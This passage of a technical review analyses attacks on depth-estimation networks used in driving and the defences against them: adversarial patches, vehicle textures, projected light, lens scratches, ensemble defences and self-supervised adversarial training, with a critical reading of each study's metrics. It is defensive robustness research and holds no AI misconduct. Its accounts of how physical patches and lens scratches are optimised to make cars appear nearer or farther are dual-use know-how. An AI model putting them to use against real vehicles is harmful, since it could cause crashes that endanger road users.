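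The segmentation results may be weak evidence about robustness. Segmentation error is 1 − IoU, which cannot exceed 1, so a network with a clean IoU of 45% can have a v of at most 0.45/0.55, or 0.82. The listed values run from 0.82 for segmentation alone to 0.97 with Euclidean depth, and are probably close to this limit, which rises with clean accuracy. In Mao and colleagues' experiments, every auxiliary task improved clean segmentation. An extra task could therefore raise v simply because the network has more accuracy to lose under attack.

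### Tuned weights and the choice of task

Ghamizi and colleagues also tried the loss weights from Taskonomy, which were tuned to stop any one task from dominating training. Under PGD these looked like an excellent defence, cutting the vulnerability of depth from between 5 and 7 to 2 or less. Auto-PGD removed nearly all of the benefit, except for depth trained with normals. The tuned weights had mostly made damaging perturbations harder for PGD to find, without removing them.

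Their own attack, WGD, also defeated the tuned weights. It weights each task's gradient by how much that task's loss has grown relative to the other tasks. With only one task, the weight is always 1, so WGD should be the same as PGD, yet it raised v for depth alone from 5.6 to 13.6. Some other difference in the settings must explain that increase, and perhaps much of the increase on multi-task networks too.

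The single-task results under Auto-PGD roughly show the random variation. With one task there are no weights to tune, so the "equal" and "tuned" figures should match. They differ by 3% for depth and normals, 9% for Euclidean depth and 17% for edges. Adding segmentation lowered v for normals by about a third in both cases, which is well outside this range.

Ghamizi and colleagues uphold only part of the original claim, that the right auxiliary task can help. They argue that the vulnerability of the individual tasks matters more than their number. When they attacked the outputs of a five-task network together, adding one output at a time, the joint loss became much more vulnerable when they added segmentation. But segmentation uses a cross-entropy loss and the other tasks use absolute errors, so its large contribution may partly reflect the scale of its loss. Segmentation was the best auxiliary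 task for protecting normals.

They also state that every single-task network had at least one less vulnerable multi-task counterpart under the stronger attacks. This is weak evidence, since the best of four task pairs would be less vulnerable than the single-task network four times out of five by chance. The claim is also false for edges under Auto-PGD, where v was 82 for edges alone and at least 135 with any added task at equal weights.

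To avoid training every combination, Ghamizi and colleagues suggest choosing auxiliary tasks by clean performance, which had a correlation of 0.98 with robustness, or by testing a smaller encoder, with a correlation of 0.94. Their p-values fit a sample of 25, presumably five main tasks with five auxiliaries each. Since v is always below 1 for segmentation and above 12 for edges, differences between main tasks could produce most of the correlation. A designer who has already decided to predict depth needs to know which auxiliary is best for depth, which a correlation over all five tasks doesn't show.

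The same group later combined auxiliary tasks with adversarial training. *GAT* (2023) reports 56.2% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and gains on chest X-rays, but both results are for classification.

### Several routes to one output

A different defence predicts each output from several versions of the same photograph. In *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021) trained eight networks on Taskonomy for each of three outputs: normals, depth and reshading (an image of how light would fall on the bare surfaces). One network takes the photograph itself as input, and the other seven take processed versions of it: two kinds of edge map, and greyscale, embossed, blurred, sharpened and wavelet images. A change in brightness that causes errors in the first network, for example, barely affects an edge map.

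The method works as follows:

1. Each network returns a prediction ẑ and an uncertainty b for every pixel. It trains on the loss |ẑ − z|/b + log b, where z is the correct value. This loss is lowest when b equals the actual error, so claiming too much or too little certainty costs the network something.
2. Networks tend to stay confident on distorted images even when they are wrong. A second round of training therefore shows them images with noise or blur and adjusts b to match the error, while holding ẑ in place.
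3. At each pixel, the method averages the eight predictions with weights proportional to 1/b².

If one route predicts a depth of 2 metres with b = 0.1 and another predicts 3 metres with b = 0.3, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the merged depth is 2.1 metres.

Yeo and colleagues attacked the method with I-FGSM, a close relative of PGD, using budgets from 2 to 16 on the 0–255 scale and at most 20 steps. They compared it with a plain network and an ordinary ensemble, whose networks all take the photograph as input and differ only in their random starting weights. The table gives mean absolute errors multiplied by 100.

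| Output and budget | Plain network | Ordinary ensemble | Merged routes | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normals, 2 | 8.2 | 7.5 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Normals, 8 | 13.0 | 13.4 | 10.4 | 5.5 |
| Normals, 16 | 14.4 | 15.7 | 12.8 | 5.5 |
| Depth, 2 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Depth, 8 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 5.9 | 2.4 |
| Depth, 16 | 9.8 | 10.5 | 6.8 | 2.7 |
| Reshading, 2 | 17.9 | 15.7 | 15.6 | 9.4 |
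| Reshading, 8 | 27.3 | 27.8 | 18.9 | 8.1 |
| Reshading, 16 | 34.4 | 35.0 | 22.0 | 8.2 |

At a budget of 8, merging the routes gave 20% less error than the plain network for normals, 29% less for depth and 31% less for reshading. The ordinary ensemble gave almost no protection at that budget, so the benefit came from the different cues rather than the number of networks. Adversarial training did better still, with about half the error of the merged routes for normals and less than half for depth and reshading.

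Yeo and colleagues treat the adversarially trained network's error as a lower bound because the network had trained on the same attack, but the bound holds only for that attack. The network's reshading error fell from 9.4 to 8.2 as the budget rose from 2 to 16. If they used the same network at every budget, I-FGSM missed perturbations that would have done more damage.

### The blind guess

Yeo and colleagues also define a "blind guess" baseline, which makes the same prediction for every image, based only on the dataset's overall statistics. The blind guess that minimises absolute error is the median training label at each pixel. Mopuri and colleagues' mean-depth predictor for KITTI is a baseline of the same kind. For normals, a blind guess is harder to beat than random directions because it reflects regularities such as floors at the bottom of the image.

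Comparing a network with the blind guess shows how much of its accuracy comes from the image. If the clean depth error were 2 and the blind guess's error were 8, in the table's units, an attack with a budget of 8 would erase about two thirds of the merged routes' advantage over the guess and make the plain network slightly worse than the guess. The published attack results don't include the blind guess's error, so they show which method did better but not whether the maps predicted under attack were still useful.

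### Was the whole ensemble under attack?

A proper test has to follow the gradient through all eight routes and the merging step, because an attack computed on the direct route alone would test only whether the noise transfers to the other seven. Yeo and colleagues imply that they did this, but don't say so explicitly in their main text. They write that different cues make it harder to create "one attack that fools all paths simultaneously", and they note that all the image-processing steps are differentiable.

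At a budget of 16, the ordinary ensemble had a higher error than the plain network on all three outputs. Noise computed on one member would normally do less damage to the others, so the attack was probably computed on the whole ensemble.

Even so, 20 steps of I-FGSM is a weak test. On the same dataset, Auto-PGD made depth look about four times as vulnerable as PGD did. Yu, Gao and Xu found that even recent attacks make ensemble defences seem much more robust than they are. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a severe case in which attacks adapted to one ensemble of classifiers cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

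An attacker could also target the uncertainty estimates. Suppose seven routes are right, with b at 0.1, and the attack makes the eighth wrong but very confident, with b at 0.01. The eighth route then has 93% of the weight. I-FGSM apparently didn't find such perturbations, since merging by uncertainty did better under attack than a plain average of the routes. But the networks had learned to give high uncertainty only on images with ordinary noise and blur. A stronger test would reward the attack directly for lowering b wherever a route is wrong.

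## Patches, vehicle textures and scratched lenses against driving depth networks

The attacks described so far change an image after the camera has recorded it, which on a real car would require access to the car's software. Physical attacks change what the camera records, by placing a printed patch or patterned surface in the scene, shining light on an object, or altering the camera's optics. Most research on them concerns driving, where misjudging the distance to a car or pedestrian could cause a crash.

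### What limits a visible attack

A visible object can change the pixels it covers by any amount, but its area limits the total change to the image. It can turn white pixels black, a change of 255 levels, whereas digital attacks usually allow about 8. A patch covering 1% of an image changes the colour values by at most 2.55 levels on average, less than a third of what a per-pixel limit of 8/255 allows.

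The attacker also can't control exactly how the patch looks in each frame. Its size, angle and brightness vary with the camera's position and the weather, printers can't reproduce every colour, and cameras lose fine detail. Researchers therefore optimise the patch P for many simulated views at once:

minimise the average over T of L(F(x, T(P)), y).

Here T is a random change in size, angle, brightness or contrast, F(x, T(P)) is the network's output when the changed patch covers part of image x, and y is the depth the attacker wants. This averaging is usually called expectation over transformation. Extra loss terms favour smooth patterns in printable colours.

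Optical attacks have other limits. Kusakabe and colleagues point out that a projector can brighten a surface but not darken it. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (He, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies scratches on a camera's lens or its cover. A scratch stays in one place and has little effect until a bright light, such as a headlight, strikes it and produces a streak in the image.

### Error on the object instead of the image

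A physical attack usually aims at one object, which may cover only a small part of the image. Suppose a car 20 metres away covers 2% of the pixels. Before the attack, the mean error is 2 metres, AbsRel is 0.10 and δ1 is 90%, both on the car and elsewhere. The attack makes the whole car appear 40 metres away and changes nothing else.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute error, whole image | 2.0 m | 2.4 m |
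| AbsRel, whole image | 0.100 | 0.118 |
| δ1, whole image | 90% | 88.2% |
| Absolute error, car | 2.0 m | 20 m |
| AbsRel, car | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| δ1, car | 90% | 0% |

The network estimates that the car is twice as far away as it is, but AbsRel over the whole image rises by only 0.018. A slight loss of accuracy across the whole image would raise AbsRel by the same amount.

Researchers therefore restrict the measurement to a mask M that covers the object. Let Dᵢ be the clean prediction at pixel i and Dᵢ′ the prediction under attack. Two common measures are the mean change and the share of the region affected:

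E_d = mean over M of |Dᵢ′ − Dᵢ|

R_a = share of pixels in M with |Dᵢ′ − Dᵢ| ≥ τ

If the threshold τ is 10 metres, an attack that changes the estimated depth of a whole car from 8 metres to 17 scores 0%, although it more than doubles the distance. A threshold on the ratio of the two depths, such as the factor of 1.25 in δ1, would count every pixel of the car.

Neither measure shows whether the object appears nearer or farther. The direction matters, because a car that seems too near may cause needless braking, while one that seems too far may cause late braking. He and colleagues use a signed relative error,

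RE = (d − g)/g,

where d is the mean predicted depth in a box around the vehicle and g is its true depth, measured by lidar. Negative values mean that the vehicle appears too near. They then subtract the network's own error on the clean image:

ΔRE = RE under attack − RE on the clean image.

For example, suppose a car is 20 metres away. If a network estimates its distance as 23 metres without an attack and 26 metres under attack, RE rises from +15% to +30%. The attack accounts for only 15 percentage points of the final error.

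A signed average can also hide damage. If an attack makes half of a car's pixels appear 10 metres nearer and the other half 10 metres farther, the average shift is zero, while E_d is 10 metres. A box around a vehicle also contains some road and background, whose depths affect the average.

In *BiTAA*, Zhang, Zhou and Yin (2025) measure the shift as the mean of log(Dᵢ′/Dᵢ) over the region. Doubling every depth gives +0.69 and halving every depth gives −0.69, so the measure treats both directions equally, unlike AbsRel. Their attack aims for a chosen shift of up to 0.10 either way, about 10.5% farther or 9.5% nearer. They also shrink the detector's box inwards to leave out unreliable pixels at its border.

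### Patches and vehicle textures from 2020 to 2024

Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues presented the first printed patches against depth networks in *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks* (2020). They designed the patches to appear 3 or 150 metres away, whatever their real distance, and tested them on two networks trained on KITTI. The error stayed in and around the patch. They reported their results as depth maps, without error figures, so readers cannot compare the attack's strength with that of later ones.

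The simpler network was easy to fool, but the more complex one resisted some patches. A patch designed to produce a depth reading of 150 metres had almost no effect on it near the bottom of the image, but worked better near the top. This fits Wong and colleagues' finding that Monodepth2 tended to predict near surfaces at the bottom of a street scene.

Yamanaka and colleagues also predicted which pixels' depths a patch could affect before choosing its pattern. For each output pixel, they summed the gradients of its depth with respect to all colour values in the patch area, then took the absolute value of the sum. The resulting map matched the observed damage well. However, gradients of opposite sign cancel in the sum, so a pixel could score zero and still be vulnerable to a pattern that brightens some parts of the patch and darkens others.

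Their patches had conspicuous patterns. In *SAAM*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) made patches that look like an ordinary picture on a wall by limiting how far each colour value could move from the original. This brings back a per-pixel limit, which the paper gives as 0.3 in one place and 0.03 in another, or about 77 and 8 levels out of 255 if the colours run from 0 to 1. They trained the patches on indoor scenes from NYUv2, not on streets.

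A patch covering 0.7% of the image gave an E_d of 0.57 on the network DiverseDepth, which Guesmi and colleagues describe as a 57% depth error. Their formula doesn't divide by depth, so E_d is a percentage only if the depth map runs from 0 to 1. Their threshold for R_a was 0.1, low enough that almost every pixel exceeded it. Across four networks, four patch sizes and two kinds of attack, R_a stayed between 96% and 99% even though E_d ranged from 0.37 to 0.62. The mask covered only the patch, so neither metric included damage to the rest of the object.

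In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) covered whole vehicles with a repeated pattern so that their attack, 3D²Fool, would work from many directions. They tested it on images from the driving simulator CARLA, with a mask covering the vehicle and a threshold of 10 metres for R_a. The table shows the results for Monodepth2 and Robustdepth, a network trained with simulated bad weather. The third row shows APARATE, the most effective of the earlier patches when repeated over the whole car.

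| Vehicle surface | Monodepth2: E_d | R_a | Robustdepth: E_d | R_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.25 m | 1.9% | 0.13 m | 0.0% |
| Random colours | 3.07 m | 7.6% | 0.24 m | 0.0% |
| APARATE | 6.88 m | 26.5% | 0.95 m | 0.7% |
| 3D²Fool | 12.75 m | 49.6% | 2.24 m | 3.2% |

On average, the vehicle texture made by Zheng and colleagues changed the estimated depth by 10 metres or more for only half of the vehicle's pixels on Monodepth2 and 3% on Robustdepth, although they write that it makes the vehicle vanish from the depth map.

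They define E_d as the difference from the prediction for an ordinary vehicle, so it should be zero in the first row, which is the ordinary vehicle itself. They may have compared the predictions with the simulator's true depths instead. If so, the texture changed Monodepth2's predictions by at least 11.5 metres on average, the difference between the last row and the first. Dividing the last row by the first would be misleading, because the error grew 17-fold on Robustdepth and 10-fold on Monodepth2, even though Robustdepth was far safer.

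The clean error also matters when comparing weather conditions. The attack appeared stronger in fog, but Zheng and colleagues attribute this to Monodepth2 being less accurate in fog even without an attack. Subtracting the network's error on an ordinary car in the same fog would separate the effect of the attack from that of the fog.

In tests with a printed texture on a 1:24 model car, E_d was 10.2 metres outdoors and 10.7 metres indoors. The network estimates depth as if the car were full-size, so these values are not distances in the real scene. A model 30 centimetres from the camera, for example, looks like a full-size car 7.2 metres away.

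A small patch can also corrupt the depth estimate for almost an entire car. *Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* reports that a patch covering 1/9 of the area (presumably the car's) caused an average depth error of 18 metres on the target car and affected over 98% of its area.

### Generated objects beside the target

*Guided Diffusion-based Generation of Adversarial Objects for Real-World Monocular Depth Estimation Attacks* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used an image generator to add ordinary-looking objects, such as a traffic cone or a pile of leaves, to a street scene. The objects don't overlap the target car, so the attack has to change the car's predicted depth without altering its pixels. Wong and colleagues had done something similar with digital noise around a pedestrian.

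The method first finds the parts of the scene that most influence the target's predicted depth. The generator then draws an object there, and gradients from the depth network steer its appearance. The goal is to double the target's predicted depth. Chen and colleagues measure the result as the signed change in the target's mean predicted depth divided by its clean value, so doubling the depth would score 1.

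They tested it on 459 KITTI scenes and compared it with AdvRM, an earlier attack that disguises a patch as a road marking.

| Network | AdvRM, one patch | One object | Four objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| DepthHints | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| ManyDepth | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| MonoDEVSNet | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Depth Anything | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

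With four objects, a target predicted to be 20 metres away would appear to be about 29 metres away on average. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that their attack consistently outperforms AdvRM holds only with two or more objects. A single object did worse than AdvRM's single patch on three of the five networks. Depth Anything, the only foundation model tested, was the network least affected by the generated objects, though they affected it more than AdvRM did.

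Two controls on Monodepth2 tested where the effect came from. Four generated objects in random places produced a shift of only 0.12. Four objects in the chosen places, generated without guidance from the depth network, produced a shift of −0.04, so adding objects alone hardly changed the target's depth.

The real-world test covered only Monodepth2 and used one printed object for each of three targets. The shift fell from 0.21 in the digital version to 0.18 for a cyclist, from 0.55 to 0.42 for a pedestrian and from 0.14 to 0.11 for a vehicle, so about 76% to 86% of the digital effect remained after printing and photography.

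### Projected light and the presence rate

Kusakabe and colleagues tried to make objects disappear from the depth map by projecting light on them. They worked with a 1:12 model of an indoor scene, not a street. Their score, the presence rate, compares the object's predicted depth with that of the background behind it:

e = mean over the object of |Dᵢ′ − Bᵢ| / |Dᵢ − Bᵢ|,

where Bᵢ is the background depth. A score of 1 means that the object is fully present, and 0 that it has merged with the background. If a locker is at 2 metres, the wall behind it is at 3 and the attack moves the locker to 2.7, e is 0.3.

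On the small version of Depth Anything V2, the attack reached a presence rate e of 0.312. If no pixel moved past the background, the attack shifted the object's predicted depth about 69% of the way to the background on average. The presence rate has two weaknesses. Pixels where the object almost touches the background can dominate the mean because their denominator is tiny, and a pixel pushed beyond the background counts as partly present.

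A pattern optimised only in simulation made half of a locker disappear in the simulation but had much less effect when shown with a real projector. Kusakabe and colleagues therefore tested each candidate pattern on the real scene during the search. They acknowledge that the projected light is easy to see.

### A lens scratch on nuScenes

An attack on the camera moves with the car and can affect any scene the car drives through. In *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024) placed an extra lens in front of the camera to make objects look larger or smaller. If the lens shrinks everything in the image to 80% of its size, another car's height in the image and its distance below the image centre both shrink to 80%. Depth calculated from either measurement then increases by 25%. This may be why the attack works on networks that judge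 distance by vertical position more than by size.

Zhou and colleagues report average error rates of 11.48% for one type of lens and 29.84% for the other. They count a lower error rate as an improvement in their targeted attack, so these figures may measure how far the predicted depth was from the depth the optics should have produced. If so, the higher rate for the second lens means that the attacker had less control, not that the attack had a stronger effect.

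A scratch is less conspicuous than an extra lens. He and colleagues modelled the streak that a scratch produces when light strikes it. They then searched for scratches that would make a chosen vehicle appear nearer or farther in every frame of a short sequence, using only the network's outputs and not its gradients. They attacked three depth networks on 892 frames from 33 scenes in nuScenes, a driving dataset with camera and lidar recordings. The table gives signed errors in per cent, and the last three columns are ΔRE.

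| Network and time | Clean RE | Random scratches | Nearer | Farther |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, day | +9.6 | −3.0 | −20.3 | +14.3 |
| Monodepth2, night | −11.2 | −7.8 | −29.1 | +8.5 |
| md4all, day | +6.6 | −1.1 | −15.7 | +11.5 |
| md4all, night | +13.9 | −3.3 | −32.4 | +23.0 |
| DCPI-Depth, day | −0.4 | −0.6 | −9.3 | +5.0 |
| DCPI-Depth, night | +2.9 | +6.2 | −8.8 | +35.9 |

He and colleagues report that the attack made vehicles appear up to 32% nearer or 36% farther. These figures measure the change caused by the attack, not the final error. At night, md4all placed vehicles 13.9% too far away before the attack, so the shift of −32.4 points left them 18.5% too near. For a car 20 metres away, the predicted distance fell from 22.8 metres to 16.3.

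Monodepth2 had a smaller shift at night but ended with a larger error, placing vehicles 40% too near, because its clean error was already in the attacker's direction. The attack in the other direction shifted its predictions by 8.5 percentage points and reduced its average error from −11.2% to −2.7%. The baseline-corrected figure therefore measures the attacker's control over the predictions, and the uncorrected figure measures how wrong the car's depth estimates are.

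DCPI-Depth predicts only relative depth, so He and colleagues had to scale its output to match lidar points in and around the target vehicle. This helps explain why the network's clean errors are so close to zero. They computed the scale from the clean prediction and reused it for the attacked one, so the scaling did not hide the shift caused by the attack.

Random scratches shifted the predicted depth less than optimised ones in every row, but they still moved Monodepth2's night-time predictions 7.8 points nearer, more than a quarter of the optimised shift.

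The main results come from the same frames that He and colleagues used to optimise the scratches. In a separate test, they optimised scratches on some scenes and scored them on others, with vehicles at similar distances and angles. They highlight the best result, in which the scratches kept about 90% of their effect. Across all 12 combinations of network, time and direction, the scratches kept between 24% and 92% of their effect, with an average of about 61%. The largest shifts on unseen vehicles were 25% nearer and 28% farther.

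The search was short, so these shifts are not an upper limit. Doubling its length strengthened the attack on Monodepth2 by an average of 2.7 points.

Scratches optimised for one depth network also affected the others, but whether vehicles appeared nearer or farther depended on the network under attack. In the largest shifts caused by transferred scratches, vehicles appeared farther to DCPI-Depth and nearer to Monodepth2 and md4all. An attacker who doesn't know which network a car uses might therefore cause the opposite of the intended error.

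### Real cameras and a stereo camera

For outdoor tests, He and colleagues mounted two cameras together, one behind a clean cover and one behind a scratched one. They had no lidar, so they used the clean camera's prediction as the reference, and the percentages below are relative to that prediction, not the true depth. On this scale, md4all's largest night-time shift on nuScenes would be about 28% instead of 32%.

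In one test with a car driving towards the cameras, the effect was strongest at predicted distances of 15 to 30 metres. By day, md4all's prediction rose by almost 30% at about 20 metres, so the car appeared to be about 26 metres away. At night, its predicted distances decreased instead. Acrylic and glass covers gave broadly similar results. He et al. report shifts of about 4.7 metres by day and 7.0 metres at night.

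Two controls help to separate the scratch from other causes:

- With clean covers on both cameras, the predictions differed by no more than about 1.5% by day. At night, the second camera's predictions were 3.3% lower for md4all and 5.7% lower for OVM3D, a network that detects objects in 3D. This difference probably exaggerates md4all's shift towards nearer depths at night and understates OVM3D's shift towards farther ones.
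- With the scratched cover in place but the car's lights off at night, the average shift was only +0.1% for md4all and −1.6% for OVM3D. The effect therefore depends on the light.

The attack also worked on a stereo camera. When He and colleagues put a scratched cover over one lens of a commercial model, the camera measured a surface 21 metres away as being about 2 metres away. The streak must have made the estimated disparity about ten times too large. The demonstration covered only one scene, so it doesn't show how often such errors would occur.

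### Filters and a retrained network

He and colleagues tested three kinds of defence on md4all. Two programs that remove lens flare reduced the night-time shift towards farther depths from 23.0% to 21.5% and 19.6%. They worked better by day, leaving 30% to 45% of the shift. One of them erased real headlights. The programs raised the processing time from 15 milliseconds per frame to about 50 and 170.

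General image enhancement gave mixed results. Of four methods, the best reduced the same shift to +15.9%, but it moved predictions on clean images by +7.8%. Another, which increases local contrast, reduced the attack's shift to +16.9% but strengthened the opposite attack from −32.4% to −37.8%.

They also retrained md4all on images with simulated scratches, then searched for new scratches to attack the retrained network. In the table, each final error is the clean error plus the shift, and all figures are in per cent.

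| md4all | Clean RE | Nearer: ΔRE | Final RE | Farther: ΔRE | Final RE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day, original | +6.6 | −15.7 | −9.1 | +11.5 | +18.1 |
| Day, retrained | +4.5 | −13.5 | −9.0 | +11.4 | +15.9 |
| Night, original | +13.9 | −32.4 | −18.5 | +23.0 | +36.9 |
| Night, retrained | +19.8 | −33.5 | −13.7 | +20.2 | +40.0 |

At night, retraining barely changed the attacker's control. The shifts were +20.2% and −33.5% after retraining, compared with +23.0% and −32.4% before. Although the positive shift became smaller, its final error rose from 36.9% to 40.0% because retraining had made the network less accurate on clean images. In the negative direction, the final error fell even though the shift grew slightly.

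He and colleagues call this adversarial training, but the scratches in the training images were random. The experiment therefore doesn't show that ordinary adversarial training, which would search for the most damaging scratches at each step, would fail. They also don't report how the retrained network performs on the old scratches, so it's unclear whether retraining helps against an attacker who doesn't adapt.

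### Effects on detection and driving

A change in predicted depth doesn't necessarily change what a car does, and most of these studies evaluate only the depth map. Chen and colleagues argue that overestimated distances could delay braking, but they didn't test this. Zheng and colleagues used a driving simulator only to produce images.

Several other studies also measured the effect on object detection. According to the survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022), a patch by Cheng and colleagues caused a mean depth error of more than 6 metres and had a 93% success rate against 3D object detection. Zhang and colleagues attacked a detector and a depth network with the same altered 3D object. They divided the change in each network's score by its score on clean input to compare how attacks transfer between the two tasks. The two ratios are not directly comparable, because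 only the detection ratio has an upper limit.

He and colleagues tested three networks that detect vehicles in 3D and estimate their distance. Scratches optimised for these detectors shifted the distance by at most 8.5%, much less than for the depth networks. By day, the detectors also lost 5% to 8% of the vehicles they had found in the clean images. Scratches optimised for depth networks shifted the detectors' distances by only about 1%, but made them miss 13% to 52% of the vehicles at night. The average shift excludes missed vehicles because they have no predicted distance, so the shift alone would make this attack look harmless.

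Two studies extended their tests to driving. Zhou and colleagues tested their lens attack in complete driving simulations in CARLA. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes a texture attack on stereo depth networks that caused missed obstacles and faulty path planning in a full driving system. The study by He and colleagues did not test driving decisions, cameras behind a windscreen, or systems that combine cameras with lidar or radar.

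## Adversarial training without depth labels, and guarantees for regression

He and colleagues retrained md4all on random scratches. Adversarial training instead searches for the perturbation that does the most damage to the network in its current state, and trains on that. If θ stands for the network's weights, adversarial training solves

minimise over θ: the average over images of [ max over |pⱼ| ≤ ε of L(F_θ(x + p), y) ].

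The inner maximization is an ordinary attack, usually a few steps of PGD, and the outer minimization trains the network on the altered images. The two alternate because the perturbations must be recomputed once the weights change. With ten PGD steps per image, each update takes about eleven passes through the network instead of one.

Both parts need a reference y. The adversarially trained multi-task networks on NYUv2 had measured depth for this, but many driving networks, including Monodepth2, can learn without any depth labels. They use pairs of images from a stereo camera or a video:

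1. The network predicts the depth of every pixel in the first image.
2. The predicted depth and the camera's movement between the images determine where each pixel should appear in the second image.
3. The training program copies the colours from those places to rebuild the first image.
4. The loss is the difference between the rebuilt image and the original.

The training data are cheap to collect but contain no true depth values, which the attack would otherwise push predictions away from and training would use to correct them.

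### Two views in place of a label

*Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) uses the rebuilt image in place of the missing depth label. It extends their method from *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*.

They take a flat picture of a car, choose a distance of 5 to 10 metres and a viewing angle of up to 30° either way, and calculate where the picture would appear in both images of a KITTI pair. They paste it into both, then perturb the car in the first image only. The network predicts depth from the perturbed image, but the training program uses that depth to rebuild the clean first image from the clean second one. The perturbation can therefore affect the loss only by changing the predicted depth.

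Suppose the focal length is 600 pixels and the cameras are 0.54 metres apart, as in KITTI. A car at 6 metres shifts by 600 · 0.54/6 = 54 pixels between the images. If the attack makes the network predict 12 metres, the program uses a shift of only 27 pixels and copies the wrong colours. Training then changes the weights to reduce the mismatch, which moves the predicted depth back towards 6 metres.

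The perturbations imitate printed patches, so Cheng and colleagues limit the changes to a tenth of the pixels but let each one change by any amount. A count of pixels has no useful gradient, so they replace it with a smooth penalty that rises steeply for a small change and then levels off. The attack minimises this penalty plus the mean of (1/D)², where D is the predicted depth, which pushes the car's predicted depth towards infinity. It also needs no depth label. The gradient of (1/D)² shrinks with the cube of the depth, so it is 64 times larger for a pixel predicted at 5 metres than for one at 20 metres, and the attack concentrates on pixels that still look near.

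Cheng and colleagues compared their method with two others that need no measured depth. Pseudo-label training uses the original network's prediction on the clean image as the label y. Contrastive training teaches the encoder to produce similar features for the clean and perturbed versions of an image, without checking the predicted depth.

### Clean accuracy and error under attack

They fine-tuned two depth networks for driving scenes, Monodepth2 and DepthHints, with each method. The first table compares the networks' predictions on ordinary KITTI images with the true depth.

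| Network and training | Absolute error | RMSE | AbsRel | δ1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, original | 2.13 m | 4.63 m | 0.106 | 87.7% |
| Monodepth2, two views | 2.16 m | 4.82 m | 0.105 | 87.4% |
| Monodepth2, pseudo-labels | 2.16 m | 4.65 m | 0.110 | 87.6% |
| Monodepth2, contrastive | 3.22 m | 6.37 m | 0.155 | 78.2% |
| DepthHints, original | 2.02 m | 4.47 m | 0.100 | 88.6% |
| DepthHints, two views | 2.12 m | 4.69 m | 0.103 | 87.7% |
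| DepthHints, pseudo-labels | 2.02 m | 4.45 m | 0.100 | 88.7% |
| DepthHints, contrastive | 3.63 m | 6.74 m | 0.209 | 69.4% |

Training on two views reduced accuracy only slightly by most measures, but it raised RMSE by 4% to 5%, so some of the larger errors grew. Training on pseudo-labels preserved RMSE better. Contrastive training seriously reduced the accuracy of both networks.

For the attacks, Cheng and colleagues pasted the car into 100 street scenes at distances of 5 to 30 metres. The next table gives the absolute error and δ1. PGD budgets use a colour scale from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.1 is about 25 levels out of 255, or three times the common budget.

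| Network and attack | Original | Two views | Pseudo-labels | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2, 1/10 of pixels | 6.08 m, 51% | 0.25 m, 98% | 0.94 m, 93% | 1.75 m, 54% |
| Monodepth2, 1/3 of pixels | 9.99 m, 34% | 0.52 m, 96% | 2.08 m, 78% | 2.65 m, 41% |
| Monodepth2, PGD 0.1 | 11.68 m, 34% | 1.53 m, 85% | 2.53 m, 71% | 12.74 m, 24% |
| Monodepth2, patch | 2.71 m, 77% | 0.39 m, 98% | 1.35 m, 89% | 6.40 m, 52% |
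| DepthHints, 1/10 of pixels | 3.19 m, 59% | 0.27 m, 99% | 0.48 m, 95% | 1.56 m, 77% |
| DepthHints, 1/3 of pixels | 6.03 m, 36% | 0.48 m, 98% | 1.64 m, 68% | 2.60 m, 69% |
| DepthHints, PGD 0.1 | 6.44 m, 36% | 1.27 m, 86% | 2.37 m, 62% | 7.59 m, 36% |
| DepthHints, patch | 0.70 m, 91% | 0.46 m, 95% | 0.53 m, 93% | 6.90 m, 49% |

Two-view training gave the lowest error in every row. Cheng and colleagues also write that every retrained network was more robust than the original against every attack, but the contrastive networks did worse than the originals under PGD 0.1 and the patch. In their introduction, they compare 0.25 metres for two-view training with 1.18 metres for pseudo-labels, but the 1.18 comes from a network trained on PGD noise. With the same type of training perturbation, the gap narrows to 0.25 against 0.94 metres. Replacing the pseudo-labels with measured depth reduced the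 0.94 only to 0.75, so label quality wasn't the main problem.

The two tables measure error against different references. The errors under attack are differences from each network's own clean prediction, so they measure stability, not accuracy. Cheng and colleagues chose the car's distance themselves, so they could also have reported the true error. They give relative error only for clean images, and readers can't calculate it for the attacks because the attack errors are averaged over cars at 5 to 30 metres.

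### Unseen attacks and unseen objects

The two-view networks in the table had trained only on changes to a tenth of the pixels, so PGD noise over the whole car was new to them. A version trained on PGD noise did slightly better against PGD 0.1 on Monodepth2 (1.38 metres against 1.53), but much worse when the attacker could change a third of the pixels (4.32 metres against 0.52). Training on large changes to a few pixels therefore carried over to small changes across many pixels better than the reverse.

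The main tests, however, used the same black SUV as the training, and the defended Monodepth2 did best on that car. With a tenth of the pixels changed, its error was 0.25 metres on the black SUV, 0.65 on a blue saloon, 1.41 on a white one, 1.57 on a grey SUV and 1.62 on a traffic barrier. For the barrier, δ1 was only 54%, and contrastive training did better. The defence still helped on these objects, as the undefended network's errors were 4.3 to 6.4 metres.

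The method also reduced the error of ManyDepth, a network that uses several video frames, from 2.68 to 0.30 metres. On NYUv2 indoor images with a perturbed square in the middle, it reduced the error of Monodepth2 from 3.87 to 0.16 metres. Cheng and colleagues also show depth maps of a real car with a printed patch on its rear. The hole caused by the patch is gone from these maps, but they give no error figures for this test.

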